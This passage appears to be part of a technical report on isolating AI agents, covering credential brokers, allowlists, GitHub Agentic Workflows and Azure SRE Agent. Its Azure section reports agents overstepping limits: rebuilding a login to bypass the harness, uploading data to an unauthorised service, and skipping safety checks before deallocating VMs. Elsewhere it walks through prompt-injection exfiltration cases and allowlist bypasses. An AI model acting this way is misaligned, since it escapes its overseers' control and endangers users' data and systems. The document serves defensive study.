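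The broker should also send each secret only to the service it belongs to. OpenAI gives every credential its own list of hosts, separate from the list of hosts the sandbox may contact. NVIDIA's *Providers* doesn't describe such a list, so a builder should test whether OpenShell would put a GitHub token into a request to another permitted host.

Secrets can also leak through replies. NVIDIA's proxy does not alter replies, and some debugging services return the headers they receive. If one of these services were on the list and the proxy added a key to a request sent there, the reply would carry the real key into the sandbox.

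### What survives a break-in

The table below, condensed from NVIDIA's *Security And Governance Model*, lists what still works after an attacker has taken over successive parts of the system. Most vendors' documents do not cover this.

| What the attacker controls | Still works in Phase I | Added in Phase II |
|---|---|---|
| The agent, for example by prompt injection | List of allowed hosts; human review of writes; audit log | Closed-by-default sandbox; credential proxy; policy check on each call |
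| An ordinary program in the agent's process | Process limits; list of allowed hosts | Limits on system calls; the proxy still holds the secrets |
| Root in the workspace | Detection of unusual traffic; kill switch; fresh VM image; cancelled login | Signed policies; secrets, if the proxy is hosted out of root's reach; logs from outside the VM |
| The hypervisor or control plane | Nothing in this design; the infrastructure provider's own controls | The same |

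The credential proxy upholds the invariant for the first two levels. An attacker who has hijacked the agent or exploited a bug in it can use the keys through the proxy but cannot read them.

It is harder to tell whether the proxy's secrets are protected from an attacker with root access. NVIDIA writes only that the proxy "can be hosted" in a way that keeps its secrets from root, and elsewhere in the same document describes hosting it outside the VM as a feature for regulated companies. So in an ordinary deployment, the proxy probably runs in the workspace VM, outside the OpenShell sandbox but under the same kernel. If so, an attacker who became root in that VM could read the keys from the proxy's memory, which would break the first invariant.

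NVIDIA also relies on signed policies at this level, because an attacker cannot forge the signature on an altered policy. But the program that checks the signature may be running in the same VM, where an attacker with root could try to replace it instead of the policy. The outer firewall is safer, as was the private network around Browser Use's VMs, because an attacker with root inside the VM has no control over it.

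The other measures are for responding after somebody notices the attack. The kill switch stops the VM and ends the user's session, and a fresh image removes anything the attacker installed. Neither cancels a key the attacker has already copied. The company would have to replace every key the proxy held, which is easier if it knows in advance which ones those are.

A compromised hypervisor or control plane is out of scope. As an optional extra, NVIDIA suggests confidential computing, in which the processor protects a VM's memory from the host machine. This may help against an untrustworthy host, but it does not fix a faulty policy.

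### Vercel's ranking of four architectures

Ubl and Arora rank four ways of arranging an agent system, from least to most secure:

1. **No boundaries.** The harness, its secrets, the files and the generated code share one machine, as in the log-file example.
2. **A broker without a sandbox.** The secrets move behind a proxy. Generated code can still read and delete everything else on the machine.
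3. **Separate machines for the harness and the generated code.** The code has no access to the harness's secrets.
4. **Separate machines and a broker.** The code can also use outside services without holding their keys.

NVIDIA's workspace puts the harness and the generated code in one VM and adds a broker, so it does not fit any of these exactly. Ubl and Arora find this insufficient because the code can still misuse the harness's access through the proxy. Anthropic's Managed Agents comes closest to the top of the ranking.

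Whether separate machines are better than a broker alone depends on the task. Separation protects the harness's secrets, but if the generated code has to call GitHub and there is no broker, somebody has to put a GitHub token in the sandbox, where the code can copy it. A broker without a sandbox would protect that token but leave the developer's files exposed. For an agent that calls many outside services, adding the broker may be the most valuable of these steps.

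The ranking is based on argument rather than tests, and Vercel sells the sandbox and broker that rank highest. The argument is still sound because each step removes something that generated code could otherwise reach.

### How other companies build the broker

Vercel's firewall runs on the host, outside the micro-VM. According to Vercel's description of the system, *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026), this means that even root inside the VM cannot turn it off. The builder lists hosts and the headers to add for each. For anything more complicated, the firewall can forward requests to the builder's own proxy, with a signed token that identifies the sandbox. That proxy could, for example, check which user the sandbox is working for before adding a key.

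With Cloudflare, the builder writes code instead of a list. *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) introduced "outbound Workers", small JavaScript programs that receive each web request from the sandbox and can log, change or refuse it. The program can identify which sandbox sent the request, so it can look up a different key for each sandbox. This would avoid Open-Inspect's shared-token problem.

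Writing code also leaves more room for mistakes. Cloudflare's GitHub example copies the request's headers and then sets `x-auth-token`. GitHub's API reads the `Authorization` header, which the example doesn't change, so a builder who adapted it carelessly could let an attacker's key through.

OpenAI's broker belongs to its Agents API, which *Introducing the Agents API* (2026) announced as a public beta in September. OpenAI runs the harness, and the customer chooses where the sandbox runs. Any sandbox outside OpenAI's cloud needs an environment key to connect. *Sandbox security* states that agent-generated code can read this key, which is why the key can only connect environments. The customer's main API key should stay outside the sandbox.

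OpenAI recommends a broker for keys to other companies' services. Sandboxes that OpenAI hosts have a built-in broker that uses placeholders, as OpenShell does, but customers who host their own sandboxes have to set up a proxy themselves. OpenAI warns that putting a key in the environment exposes it to the agent's code, even if the key was fetched from a secrets manager.

| | NVIDIA OpenShell | Vercel | Cloudflare | OpenAI-hosted sandbox |
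|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the sandbox holds | Placeholder | Nothing | Nothing | Placeholder |
| How the secret gets in | Proxy replaces the placeholder | Firewall adds or overwrites a header | Builder's code adds a header | Proxy replaces the placeholder |
| What limits where it goes | Network policy | Host, method, path and other request details | Whatever the code checks | The credential's own list of hosts |
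| An attacker's key in the request | Probably passes | Overwritten if a rule covers the request | Overwritten if the code sets the same header | Probably passes |

The products also differ in how quickly a new key takes effect. Cloudflare's system uses it from the next request, while OpenAI's existing sandboxes keep the old one. Deleting a credential stored with OpenAI also doesn't stop a running session or cancel the key with the service that issued it, so a customer responding to an attack has to do both separately.

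### Gaps in a list of hosts

Vercel's and Cloudflare's sandboxes can reach the whole internet by default, so an egress allowlist (a list of hosts the sandbox may contact) is useful there only if the builder turns it on. OpenShell's sandboxes can't reach any host until someone adds it to the list.

Agents need some hosts only briefly. A coding agent usually has to download packages before it can run a project, but it may not need the package registry afterwards. Vercel and Cloudflare both let trusted code open network access to install packages and close it before the agent starts work, without restarting the sandbox.

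Checking only the hostname leaves several ways around the allowlist. Khan (2026), in *Your AI Coding Agent Can't Steal What It Never Had*, tested Docker's agent sandboxes, which keep keys in a proxy on the host computer. The agent made authenticated calls to Anthropic with no key in its environment. But `github.com` was on the allowlist, and Khan could connect to it on every port tried, including the SSH port. A broker that adds HTTP headers cannot read or change SSH traffic. In principle, an attacker could supply an SSH key and have the agent push the company's code to the attacker's repository.

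Khan also found that the sandbox could look up the addresses of blocked sites. The Trail of Bits attack on browser agents showed that the lookup itself can carry stolen data. Vercel applies its list of domains to lookups, but a policy that lists only IP ranges leaves lookups unrestricted. According to Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic*, a sandbox with public internet access switched off can send lookups only to Cloudflare's servers, so it can't contact an attacker's DNS server directly. Cloudflare's servers might still pass on a lookup for a domain the attacker owns, so this restriction is probably weaker than a filter on domain names.

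Domain fronting is another way around the list. A program names a permitted host at the start of the connection, then asks for an unlisted site inside the encrypted request. If the same company serves both sites, the request may reach the unlisted one. According to Vercel's documentation, its firewall does not prevent this by default, although many hosting companies reject such requests. A builder can prevent it by having the firewall decrypt the connection and overwrite the `Host` header.

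### Harmful requests with a valid key

A broker prevents credential theft but not misuse, so it will add the GitHub token even when injected text leads an agent to delete a branch. The log may not help much afterwards, because Anthropic observes that when injected text leads an agent to send data out, the log shows only a successful, authorised call.

Rules about methods and paths limit what the agent can do. In Tuttle's example, code may submit results to one address of an API but may not read anything else from the API. For an agent that only reads GitHub issues, the builder could allow `GET` requests and reject the rest.

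This works well only when the method and path show what the request does. Many services use GraphQL, a query language in which reading and deleting can both be `POST` requests to the same address that differ only in the body, so a rule about paths can't distinguish them. OpenShell can inspect GraphQL operations by name, so a builder can allow the operation that lists issues and block the one that deletes a repository.

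### Data leaving through a permitted host

NVIDIA warns that "each allowed endpoint is a potential data exfiltration path". In the earlier Cowork attack, the security firm PromptArmor hid instructions in a document, and the files left through Anthropic's own API, one of the few destinations the VM could reach. The firm's report, *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, appeared in January 2026, two days after Anthropic released Cowork as a research preview.

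The demonstration used a folder of property documents, and the stolen file contained financial details and partial social security numbers. Nobody had to approve the upload. PromptArmor first used Claude Haiku, a smaller model, but a similar attack worked on Claude Opus 4.5, which is better at resisting injections. The researcher Johann Rehberger had already reported the underlying weakness in Claude's chat product. According to PromptArmor, Anthropic had acknowledged the report but had not fixed the problem.

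The request went to an allowed host and the sandbox was not breached, but the proxy did not check whose account the request used. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that accepts only the session's own token and blocks headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch data themselves. Anthropic now treats allowlisting a host as permission to use every function available there.

Vercel's method would have had a similar effect if a rule had covered the request, because the firewall would have overwritten the attacker's key and the files would have gone to the company's own account. Rejecting the request, as Anthropic does, seems better because an unfamiliar key is a clear sign of an attack. OpenShell's special address for model calls would probably have stopped the upload too, since the sandbox would have had no direct route to Anthropic's API.

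The fix covers only one host. Pluto Security's *Inside Claude Cowork* found that the proxy decrypts traffic to Anthropic's API but lets connections to GitHub and two package registries through without decrypting them. An attacker could open an account at any of these three services, and if a prompt injection supplied that account's key, the proxy could not detect it.

Network rules are worth this trouble because the model cannot be relied on to refuse malicious instructions. In a February 2026 exercise, an Anthropic researcher tricked an employee into pasting a malicious prompt into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network traffic would have stopped the theft, because the instructions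 came from the user.

A service with public pages can leak data even if the broker checks whose account each request uses. On GitHub, for example, an injected agent could use the company's own token, if the token allows it, to post the billing code as a gist, a public text snippet, where the attacker could read it. To prevent this, the broker has to allow only requests for the company's own repositories, such as those whose paths begin with `/repos/` and the company's name. It also has to block or inspect requests to GitHub's GraphQL address, because their path doesn't identify a repository.

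## GitHub Agentic Workflows: holding back and checking what an agent writes

Unlike a proxy that adds keys, which has to check each request as it arrives, GitHub Agentic Workflows holds back an agent's changes to GitHub until the agent has stopped running. It then checks the changes before a separate job makes them.

GitHub Agentic Workflows runs agents inside GitHub Actions, which starts jobs automatically when something happens in a repository, such as a new commit or issue. A maintainer describes a task in a Markdown file, and a compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow. Typical tasks are labelling issues, explaining failed tests and updating documentation. Previews began in February 2026, and the full release followed on October 28 (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*). GitHub's website is the frontend, so on a public repository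 much of the agent's input comes from strangers, and usually nobody watches the agent work.

### Why an Actions job is a single zone

A GitHub Actions job runs on a virtual machine called a runner. *Under the hood*, GitHub's March 2026 account of the security design, explains that everything in a job shares one "trust domain", GitHub's name for a trust zone. Keys are stored in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the runner can read.

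This shared access suits ordinary automation. One step can log in to a service or install a compiler for the next step to use, and the maintainers wrote the scripts, which do much the same thing on every run. An agent in the same job has the same access, but a stranger's text can influence what it does. It could search configuration files, SSH keys and old logs for secrets, then leak them without an outside server by hiding them in a public issue or comment.

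GitHub assumes that a hijacked agent will try to read and change things it shouldn't, communicate over unintended channels, and abuse permitted ones. GitHub's *Security Architecture* adds that a compromised component may depart from the expected sequence of steps to confuse the rest of the system. The design does not cover hardware attacks or covert channels, where information leaks through something not meant to carry it. For example, an agent could leak a few bits through the number of pull requests it opens.

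### Three layers of defence

GitHub divides the defences into three layers, each of which should limit the damage when the one above it fails.

| Layer | What it consists of | What it controls | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning (top) | The workflow's stages and the checks between them | What may happen at each stage, and what passes to the next | A stage permits too much, or a check has a bug |
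| Configuration | The compiler, the list of allowed domains, the tool settings, the placement of tokens | Which components exist, what they can reach and which tokens they get | A mistake in the settings, or a token with too much access |
| Substrate (bottom) | The runner, its kernel, Docker and three trusted containers | The separation of memory, processes and network traffic | A bug in any of these |

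If a maintainer lets the agent post unlimited comments, which is a failure of planning, the agent can flood an issue with spam. It still cannot delete the repository, because the configuration gave it no token for that. If the maintainer also allows traffic to every domain, the agent can send out any file it can read, but the substrate still stops it from reading the model provider's key in another container's memory. GitHub acknowledges that if the substrate fails, the guarantees of the upper layers may fail too.

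The upper layers do less to compensate for mistakes in the layers below. Planning can confine a compromised component to its own stage, but it cannot correct a token that gives access to too many repositories.

The compiler catches some mistakes before a workflow runs. In strict mode, the default, it refuses to give the agent's job write permissions and rejects wildcards in the list of domains. It also pins each third-party component to an exact version, so an attacker who takes over the component's project cannot quietly replace it.

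A container isolates the agent less strongly than a dedicated VM would, and the October release added a choice of micro-VMs, according to Rojas.

### Which container holds which secret

The model provider's key and the tool credentials stay out of the agent's container:

- The agent's container holds no keys. The harness and any commands that the model writes run here.
- The firewall passes web traffic only to listed domains. It gives up its power to change the network rules before the agent starts.
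- The API proxy holds the model provider's key and adds it to model calls, much as a credential broker does.
- The MCP gateway holds the credentials for tools. It starts each MCP server in a separate container and gives GitHub's own server a token for reading repositories.

To read an issue, the agent sends a request through the firewall to the gateway, which passes it to the GitHub MCP server. That server adds the token and calls GitHub.

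GitHub warns builders not to rely on the API proxy to distinguish between callers inside the agent's container. A script planted there through prompt injection can therefore run up charges for model calls, capped by default at $10 per run.

The gateway would be the most dangerous container if compromised, because it can use the Docker socket, the interface through which programs control Docker. A program with that access can usually start a new container with the runner's whole disk attached, so an attacker who took over the gateway would be close to controlling the runner. The gateway must also process replies from MCP servers that GitHub does not trust.

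### Lending the agent the runner's tools

An Actions job often begins by installing particular versions of Python, Node.js or a compiler on the runner. An agent in a clean container would have none of them. Installing them again would duplicate the setup and require the firewall to allow more download sites. Many coding agents also break without access to the whole machine.

GitHub's March account describes a compromise:

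1. The system makes the runner's entire file system available inside the agent's container at `/host`, but read-only.
2. It covers selected paths with empty folders held in memory. The original files still exist on the runner, but the agent finds nothing there.
3. It starts the agent in a chroot jail, which makes `/host` look like the top of the file system. Python is then at its usual address, and scripts that expect it there work.

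A chroot jail is a weak barrier by itself because a process with root privileges can often break out of it. Here it mainly makes file paths resolve correctly, and the surrounding container provides the isolation.

Covering selected paths is riskier because somebody has to know every place a secret might be. If a setup step saves a cloud key in an unusual folder, the agent can read it. *Security Architecture* describes a narrower version that shares only some system directories, but it also lets the agent read and write the user's home directory and `/tmp`. Many tools save their logins in the home directory, so a maintainer should avoid logging in to other services before the agent starts.

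A hijacked agent could also use its write access to the home directory to change a tool's settings, which a later step in the same job might load outside the container. GitHub reduces this risk by applying the agent's changes to the repository in separate jobs, which get a new VM on GitHub's own runners.

### One run, from an issue to three pull requests

Suppose the maintainers of a public billing library want an agent to fix small bugs that users report. The workflow allows one comment and up to three pull requests, the limit GitHub uses as its example. (The default is one pull request, and the maintainer has to raise it.)

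A stranger opens a GitHub issue about a real rounding error and, in the same issue, asks the agent to open five pull requests, delete an old branch, and post a comment containing any passwords it finds and a link to a "migration guide".

1. Before the agent starts, a job checks that the event may trigger the workflow and cleans the issue's text. It disables HTML tags and mentions of other users, and removes links to unlisted domains. The request for five pull requests is plain English, so it survives.
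2. The agent reads the issue and the code, and follows the stranger's instructions. Each time it asks to change something on GitHub, the safe outputs server records the request in a file. Nothing on GitHub changes yet.
3. The agent exits. A program searches the saved files for the exact values of the workflow's secrets and masks any it finds.
4. A second AI agent reviews the recorded requests, the code changes and the original prompt. It has no write permissions and returns only a pass or a fail. A fail ends the run.
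5. Ordinary software without a language model filters the requests by type and number, moderates their content and removes secrets.
6. Separate jobs carry out what remains. The job that posts a comment gets permission to write to issues, while the one that opens a pull request can also write code.

The table assumes that the AI reviewer notices nothing.

| What the agent asked for | What happens |
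|---|---|
| Five pull requests | At most three go through |
| Deleting a branch | Blocked, because the workflow does not list this action |
| A comment with a link to the attacker's site | The comment appears without the link |
| A comment with one of the workflow's own keys | The key is masked |
| A comment with a password from an old commit | Probably goes through |
| A pull request with a hidden flaw | Goes through, and a person has to catch it |

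The password probably gets through because the masking step looks only for secrets listed in the workflow, and this one isn't listed. The step would also miss a listed key that the agent had written backwards. A maintainer can add a scanner such as TruffleHog, which searches for text that looks like a credential.

The limit of three pull requests keeps a run from opening too many, but it does not assess their quality, so all three could be the attacker's. Because the limit applies to each run separately, a stranger who opens 100 issues could trigger 100 runs, which could produce 300 pull requests and cost up to $1,000. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* describes a cap on how often one user can trigger a workflow. With a cap of five runs an hour, one account could cause at most 15 pull requests and $50 of spending an hour, although an attacker can open more accounts.

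Listing the allowed actions is the most dependable of these checks because nobody has to interpret text. It has one surprising exception, described in GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)*. If GitHub refuses to create a pull request, the system opens an issue instead, unless a maintainer has turned this off.

The AI reviewer can catch problems that fixed rules miss, such as a backdoor in a code change. But it reads text that the attacker influenced, and by default it uses the same AI engine as the agent, so an injection that works on one may well work on the other.

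These checks also apply only to writes that go through safe outputs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) points out that they do not cover write permissions given directly to the agent, or custom jobs that a maintainer adds. A request to an allowed website isn't held back either.

### GitLost: private code in a permitted comment

In July 2026, Noma Security published an attack that needed only one permitted comment. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The workflow read the issue's text and posted a reply, and it could also read other repositories in the organisation, including private ones.

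The researchers wrote an issue that seemed to come from a sales executive after a customer meeting. In it, they asked about the colour of a login page and the contents of the public repository's README file. They ended with a request, beginning with "Additionally", for the same file from a private repository called `testlocal`. The agent answered all three questions in a public comment. The private file contained only a note that the repository was a developer's test, but the same method would work on anything the agent could read.

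MCP Directory's *GitLost* examined the workflow the researchers had published. Its GitHub token was read-only, and the workflow could write only comments. The rules for writes checked the type of action but accepted any content. The comment contained no key or suspicious link, so the fixed checks had nothing to remove.

The workflow file requested read access only to its own repository. The access to `testlocal` came from a separate, broader token that the researchers had created. Several developers objected that this was the researchers' mistake and not a vulnerability in GitHub, whose documentation already advised giving tokens as little access as possible. MCP Directory replied that a demonstration has to set up the conditions it tests, and that what matters is how many organisations have a similar token, though it offered only a guess and no figures.

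The developers are right about the cause, but the mistake is easy to make. Open-Inspect's shared GitHub App token has the same weakness.

Anyone with a GitHub account can usually open an issue in a public repository, but assigning it takes extra permissions, an obstacle the demonstration did not test. Levi writes that an automation assigned the issue, while MCP Directory reports that the researchers assigned it themselves. An outside attacker would need an organisation that routinely assigns new issues, or a workflow with a different trigger. Levi says the attack worked with other triggers too.

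The accounts also differ on which safeguard the word "Additionally" bypassed. MCP Directory says it was the AI reviewer. Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) says that Copilot's built-in guardrails refused the request until the word was added, although the published workflow names Claude as its model. Levi writes that the model reframed its output instead of refusing, which sounds more like the agent than a reviewer that returns a pass or a fail. In either case, private code should not depend solely on a defence that one word can defeat.

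A fixed rule could have stopped the leak without interpreting the comment. The gateway can detect which repositories the agent has read. If one of them is private, the system could block all public posts for the rest of that run. This rule resembles Bhattarai and Vu's labels for confidential data. It would block some harmless comments, but a maintainer could approve those by hand. In March, GitHub said it planned rules based on whether a repository is public or private.

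### GitHub's response

According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, GitHub knew that Noma would publish but did not reply to questions from The Register. Noma had proposed that the documentation warn about sharing keys between repositories, but GitHub had not yet added the warning. By the end of July, Callahan (2026) reported in *GitLost* that GitHub had updated its documentation to describe the vulnerable configuration but had issued neither a security advisory nor a CVE (an entry in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities).

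GitHub advised limiting each token to one repository, restricting what public-facing workflows can write, restricting whose text the agent acts on, and having a person review the output. Limiting the token matters most, because the agent cannot leak files that the token does not let it read.

Maintainers can also use the workflow file to limit which repositories the agent can read. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that restricts the agent to one repository, one owner's repositories or public repositories. The setting can reduce the access a token grants but never extend it. The public option would have stopped GitLost, and a workflow that only answers questions about public code would lose nothing by using it.

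A related setting hides text written by anyone below a chosen level of trust. On public repositories, it allows only text from owners, members and collaborators by default. This protects strongly against strangers, but a workflow that handles bug reports from the public has to relax the setting, as in the billing example.

According to GitHub's reference page, if a maintainer sets the trust level but leaves out the list of repositories, the list defaults to all of them. The trust level then limits whose text the agent reads, but the agent can still read every repository its token can access. An injection can also get past the trust level if a trusted colleague pastes a stranger's message into an issue, because the text then appears under the colleague's name.

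The October release added "enclaves", which Rojas describes as a way to prevent leaks in workflows that use several repositories. The release also lets maintainers require a person's approval before any job that writes can run. A reviewer who knew that `testlocal` was private would probably have stopped the comment, unless they approved it out of habit.

### What an investigator can reconstruct

GitHub logs activity at each boundary between components:

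- The firewall records network requests and their destinations.
- The API proxy records metadata about model calls.
- The MCP gateway and servers record each tool call.
- Monitoring inside the agent's container records sensitive actions, such as reading environment variables.

The system also saves the prompt, the agent's recorded requests and its code changes with the run. A maintainer can download them with `gh aw logs` or investigate a single run with `gh aw audit`.

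An investigator could trace a leak like GitLost backwards from the public comment. Metadata that the system attaches to the comment identifies the run that posted it. The saved prompt contains the instructions from the issue, and the gateway's log includes the call that read the private README. The recorded request contains the comment as the agent wrote it. These records would establish which repository leaked and who wrote the issue, but not why the model obeyed.

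Detecting the leak is harder. Every request in the GitLost run was allowed, so an alarm that looks for a burst of refusals would not go off. MCP Directory recommends an alert whenever an agent reads a repository other than the one that triggered its run. This would produce false alarms in workflows that need several repositories, but those are probably the workflows most worth watching.

The monitoring inside the agent's container is the least reliable of these records, because code that takes over the container may be able to disable it. Anyone with write access to the repository can also delete the saved files, so they are not tamper-resistant.

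On a public repository, holding back a comment does not guarantee that its contents stay private, because anyone signed in to GitHub can download the log files saved with a run. If the AI reviewer had blocked the GitLost comment, the private text would presumably still have been in the saved record of the agent's requests. GitHub masks known secrets in these files before saving them, even when a run fails, but it has no list of private code to search for.

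### What it costs to wait

The agent never sees the result of its writes, so it cannot learn the number of an issue it asked to create or whether GitHub accepted its pull request. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* explains that each request returns an identifier, which confirms that the system has recorded the request but not that it will succeed.

This complicates even simple sequences. To open an issue and then mention it in a comment, the agent has to use a temporary ID, which the system later replaces with the real number. The agent can also make the comment depend on the issue, so that the comment will not appear if creating the issue fails. The agent has exited by then, so it cannot try anything else.

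The delay matters more when the agent needs to react to the results of what it writes. Many projects run their full tests only after someone opens a pull request. If those tests fail, an agent that can write immediately, like the one in Open-Inspect, can read the error and push a correction in the same session. In GitHub's system, the failure has to trigger another run, in which a new agent has to work out what the last one was doing.

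The agent can avoid some of this by running tests before it exits, which is one reason to give it the runner's tools. But it cannot run tests that need a production password or a different operating system. Staged writes also work poorly in emergencies, because an agent that restarts a broken service has to see whether the restart worked.

A few extra minutes make almost no difference when an agent is labelling issues or updating documentation overnight. Required human approval can add hours, but an unattended documentation change can usually wait until morning.

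Waiting also prevents a hijacked agent from rewording a refused request within a run until something gets through, because staged writes make it submit everything before the final checks run. The attacker can still open another issue and try again, and the GitLost researchers did test several wordings. But each attempt takes a new run and leaves another public issue for the maintainers to notice.

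Maintainers can test a workflow in a preview mode, which runs the agent and shows the proposed changes without making them. Testing the workflow on an issue that asks for a private file would show whether the token is too broad. Maintainers should run this test in a private repository, where strangers cannot download the results.

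## Azure SRE Agent: authorising actions on production systems

Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent repairs live services on Azure, the company's cloud platform. (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping online services running.) When an alert arrives, the agent reads logs and settings to look for a cause. It can then restart a server, add capacity or change a firewall rule. GitHub holds an agent's changes back until it has finished, but that would not work for repairs to a live service. According to sanchitmehta (2026), who helped build the Azure agent, it handles tens of thousands of incident investigations a week.

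Keeping secrets out of the sandbox prevents less harm with an SRE agent than with a coding agent. An agent that is allowed to restart servers can take a shop's website offline with one badly timed restart, using only the access its owner gave it.

### Four failures without an attacker

In August 2026, after a year of running the agent in production, Microsoft published *Stop restricting the agent. Start restricting its environment*. The company described four failures, none of which involved an attacker:

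- During an early test, the agent's GitHub token expired while it was opening a pull request. The agent read the harness's source code, rebuilt the login procedure, got a researcher to complete the login, and saved the new tokens to disk.
- An alert contained a screenshot, but the agent had no tool for reading images. It found a free text-recognition service on the public internet and uploaded the image. This was a test image, but it could have been a customer's data.
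- The agent found a credential that a customer had left in a repository. It repeated the credential in its report and stored a copy in its long-term memory, along with a reminder not to use it.
- The agent had instructions to deallocate virtual machines (stop them and release their hardware) only after five safety checks. The logging service failed after the third check. The agent remembered a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead.

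Microsoft derives three classes of attack from these cases: bypassing the harness, leaking sensitive information, and disrupting production systems. The GitHub login bypassed the harness, which was supposed to issue the agent's credentials. The screenshot and the saved credential were leaks, and the deallocated VM was a disruption. An attacker who can write to a log that the agent reads could try to cause any of these problems deliberately.

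The VM failure is the hardest to prevent with the designs in the earlier sections. The agent had valid authority and contacted a permitted service, so neither a credential broker nor a list of allowed hosts would have prevented the failure.

In the screenshot case, the agent could reach a service that nobody had authorised it to use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given agents open internet access for a hacking exercise. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs. No agent escaped its sandbox, but the network allowed connections that the exercise did not authorise.

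### Moving the controls out of the agent's reach

Microsoft's first design put the harness, the agent's code, the tools and the credentials on one machine. Microsoft could add checks to the harness, but code on the same machine could read, change or bypass them.

Microsoft now runs the model's reasoning and the harness in a trusted runtime. Tools and agent-written code run in a separate micro-VM for each agent. The agent can inspect files and start programs there, but the rules on credentials, tools and network access are outside the VM. The network blocks outgoing connections unless a rule allows them, so a second attempt to upload a screenshot to an unknown service would fail.

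Tools such as `git` still have to log in, so they receive a handle, which a proxy outside the VM exchanges for the real credential. A handle resembles OpenShell's placeholders, but it works only once, for one tool call, one destination and one operation. If `git` receives a handle for pushing a branch to one repository, code in the VM cannot use it to reach another repository or post a public gist.

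Microsoft's security documentation for the product is less consistent. One passage describes an identity service that gives a short-lived token to the tool's process, while another states that tool code never handles tokens. If a token does enter the process, malicious code there could read it, although the token would be valid only for that call. The August article supports the second passage.

Handles don't protect a secret that is part of the data. A command can return a database password in its normal output, which the model then reads. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes secrets from tool output before the model reads it, but the filter can remove only the secrets it recognises.

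Several people usually share one agent, so the control plane also has to account for who is making a request. A junior user could turn the agent into a confused deputy, or use its shared memory to teach it a habit that later affects an administrator's session. Microsoft therefore sets up each session according to the caller's role. Readers can watch, users can chat, operators can manage shared settings, and only administrators can approve high-privilege actions. The role also determines which tools and memory the session includes and which credentials the proxy adds.

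This works only if every entry point to the service has such a check. In August 2026, INCIBE's *CVE-2026-62830* (2026) listed a missing authorisation check in Azure SRE Agent, with a severity of 9.9 out of 10. An attacker who already had some access could use it to gain more. The Dutch NCSC reported that Microsoft had already fixed the flaw centrally.

### One repair, from alert to log

In *Reactive Incident Response with Azure SRE Agent*, Samaddar (2026) deliberately broke a demonstration website by switching off public network access to its database. The repair took place in February, before Microsoft described its new design, so the steps below combine Samaddar's timings with the current documentation.

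1. The alert fires at 07:59. The agent finds that all 80 recent calls to the database have failed, and traces this to the network setting by 08:10. It proposes switching public access back on.
2. The command will run under the agent's managed identity, an account for software whose credentials Azure looks after. According to Microsoft's *Execute Mitigations*, this identity can only read until an administrator gives it a role that allows changes. The role can cover one resource, a group of resources or a whole subscription.
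3. The service checks the command against its policy. Hooks, which are checks that an administrator writes, come first. Rules about particular tools come next, followed by the default approval settings. The service refuses all delete commands, and all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets.
4. The agent is in Review mode, so a command that changes something waits for a person. Samaddar approves it at 08:16.
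5. A new process in the sandbox runs two commands, and the proxy adds the credential as each request leaves. One command switches on public access, and the other adds a firewall rule.
6. The agent queries the database's records again. All 65 recent calls have succeeded, and at 08:20 it reports the repair as complete.
7. The log records the commands, the approval and the results.

If the managed identity lacks the necessary permission, Azure refuses the command and the agent displays the reason. The button then changes from "Approve action" to "Grant permissions". An administrator who clicks it lets the agent run the command once more with the administrator's credentials. This is a bigger decision than an ordinary approval because it gives the agent permissions it did not have.

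The repair worked, but the firewall rule opened the database to traffic from any Azure service, not only the website. Samaddar chose the rule because it was fast, and recommends a narrower one for production. Every check in the list had passed. When a person can approve a risky repair, the safety of the repair depends on that person's judgement.

### Human review or standing credentials

Human review is slow. Samaddar's database repair took about 20 minutes, including six minutes waiting for approval. A second demonstration, with an overloaded VM, took 39 minutes, and 32 of those went to approval of the first command, which only listed the running processes.

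An agent with standing credentials, which it can use at any time without asking, could have acted without waiting. However, the agent that skipped two safety checks also acted without waiting for anyone. Microsoft wants a middle ground where the control plane grants authority for one task and withdraws it when the task ends.

Microsoft reports that, for now, the agent in production reads freely, waits for approval before any change, and cannot delete. The product documentation also describes an Autonomous mode, in which the agent makes changes without a person's approval. An "ask" rule has no effect in this mode because the service approves the request automatically. A customer who writes such a rule should check which mode the agent is in.

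Microsoft considers requiring approval for every change too crude, since restarting a test machine and restarting a critical database are different decisions. It is building a guard, separate from the agent's own reasoning, that scores the operation, the target and the evidence for acting. Low-risk actions with current evidence would go ahead, and the rest would wait. Microsoft calls this the least settled part of its design. If the guard is a language model, it will have the same weakness as GitHub's AI reviewer.

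The control plane could have prevented the VM failure without a risk score, by refusing to deallocate the machine until it held five successful results from that run. But such a rule has to cover every route to the action. Microsoft found that its approval policy never checked the path the deallocation took, and later closed another gap that left a blocked action possible through a different tool.

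### One command that can read or kill

The overloaded VM shows why the name of a tool is too little to approve. The agent used the same Azure command twice, first to list processes and then to stop two of them. Shortened, the commands were:

```
az vm run-command invoke -n sre-demo-vm --scripts "Get-Process"
az vm run-command invoke -n sre-demo-vm --scripts "Stop-Process -Id 3164 -Force; Stop-Process -Id 2776 -Force"
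```

The tool, the Azure command and the machine are identical, and only the script differs. If an engineer sees the request to list processes and approves `az vm run-command invoke` in general, the agent can run any PowerShell script on that machine, including one that erases its files. If the engineer approves the first line exactly as written, the agent can only list processes.

Approving arguments in advance can also save time. If an administrator had already allowed the `Get-Process` script, the agent could have run it immediately instead of waiting 32 minutes. The engineer would still have had to approve stopping the processes, so the total time saved depends on when the engineer was available.

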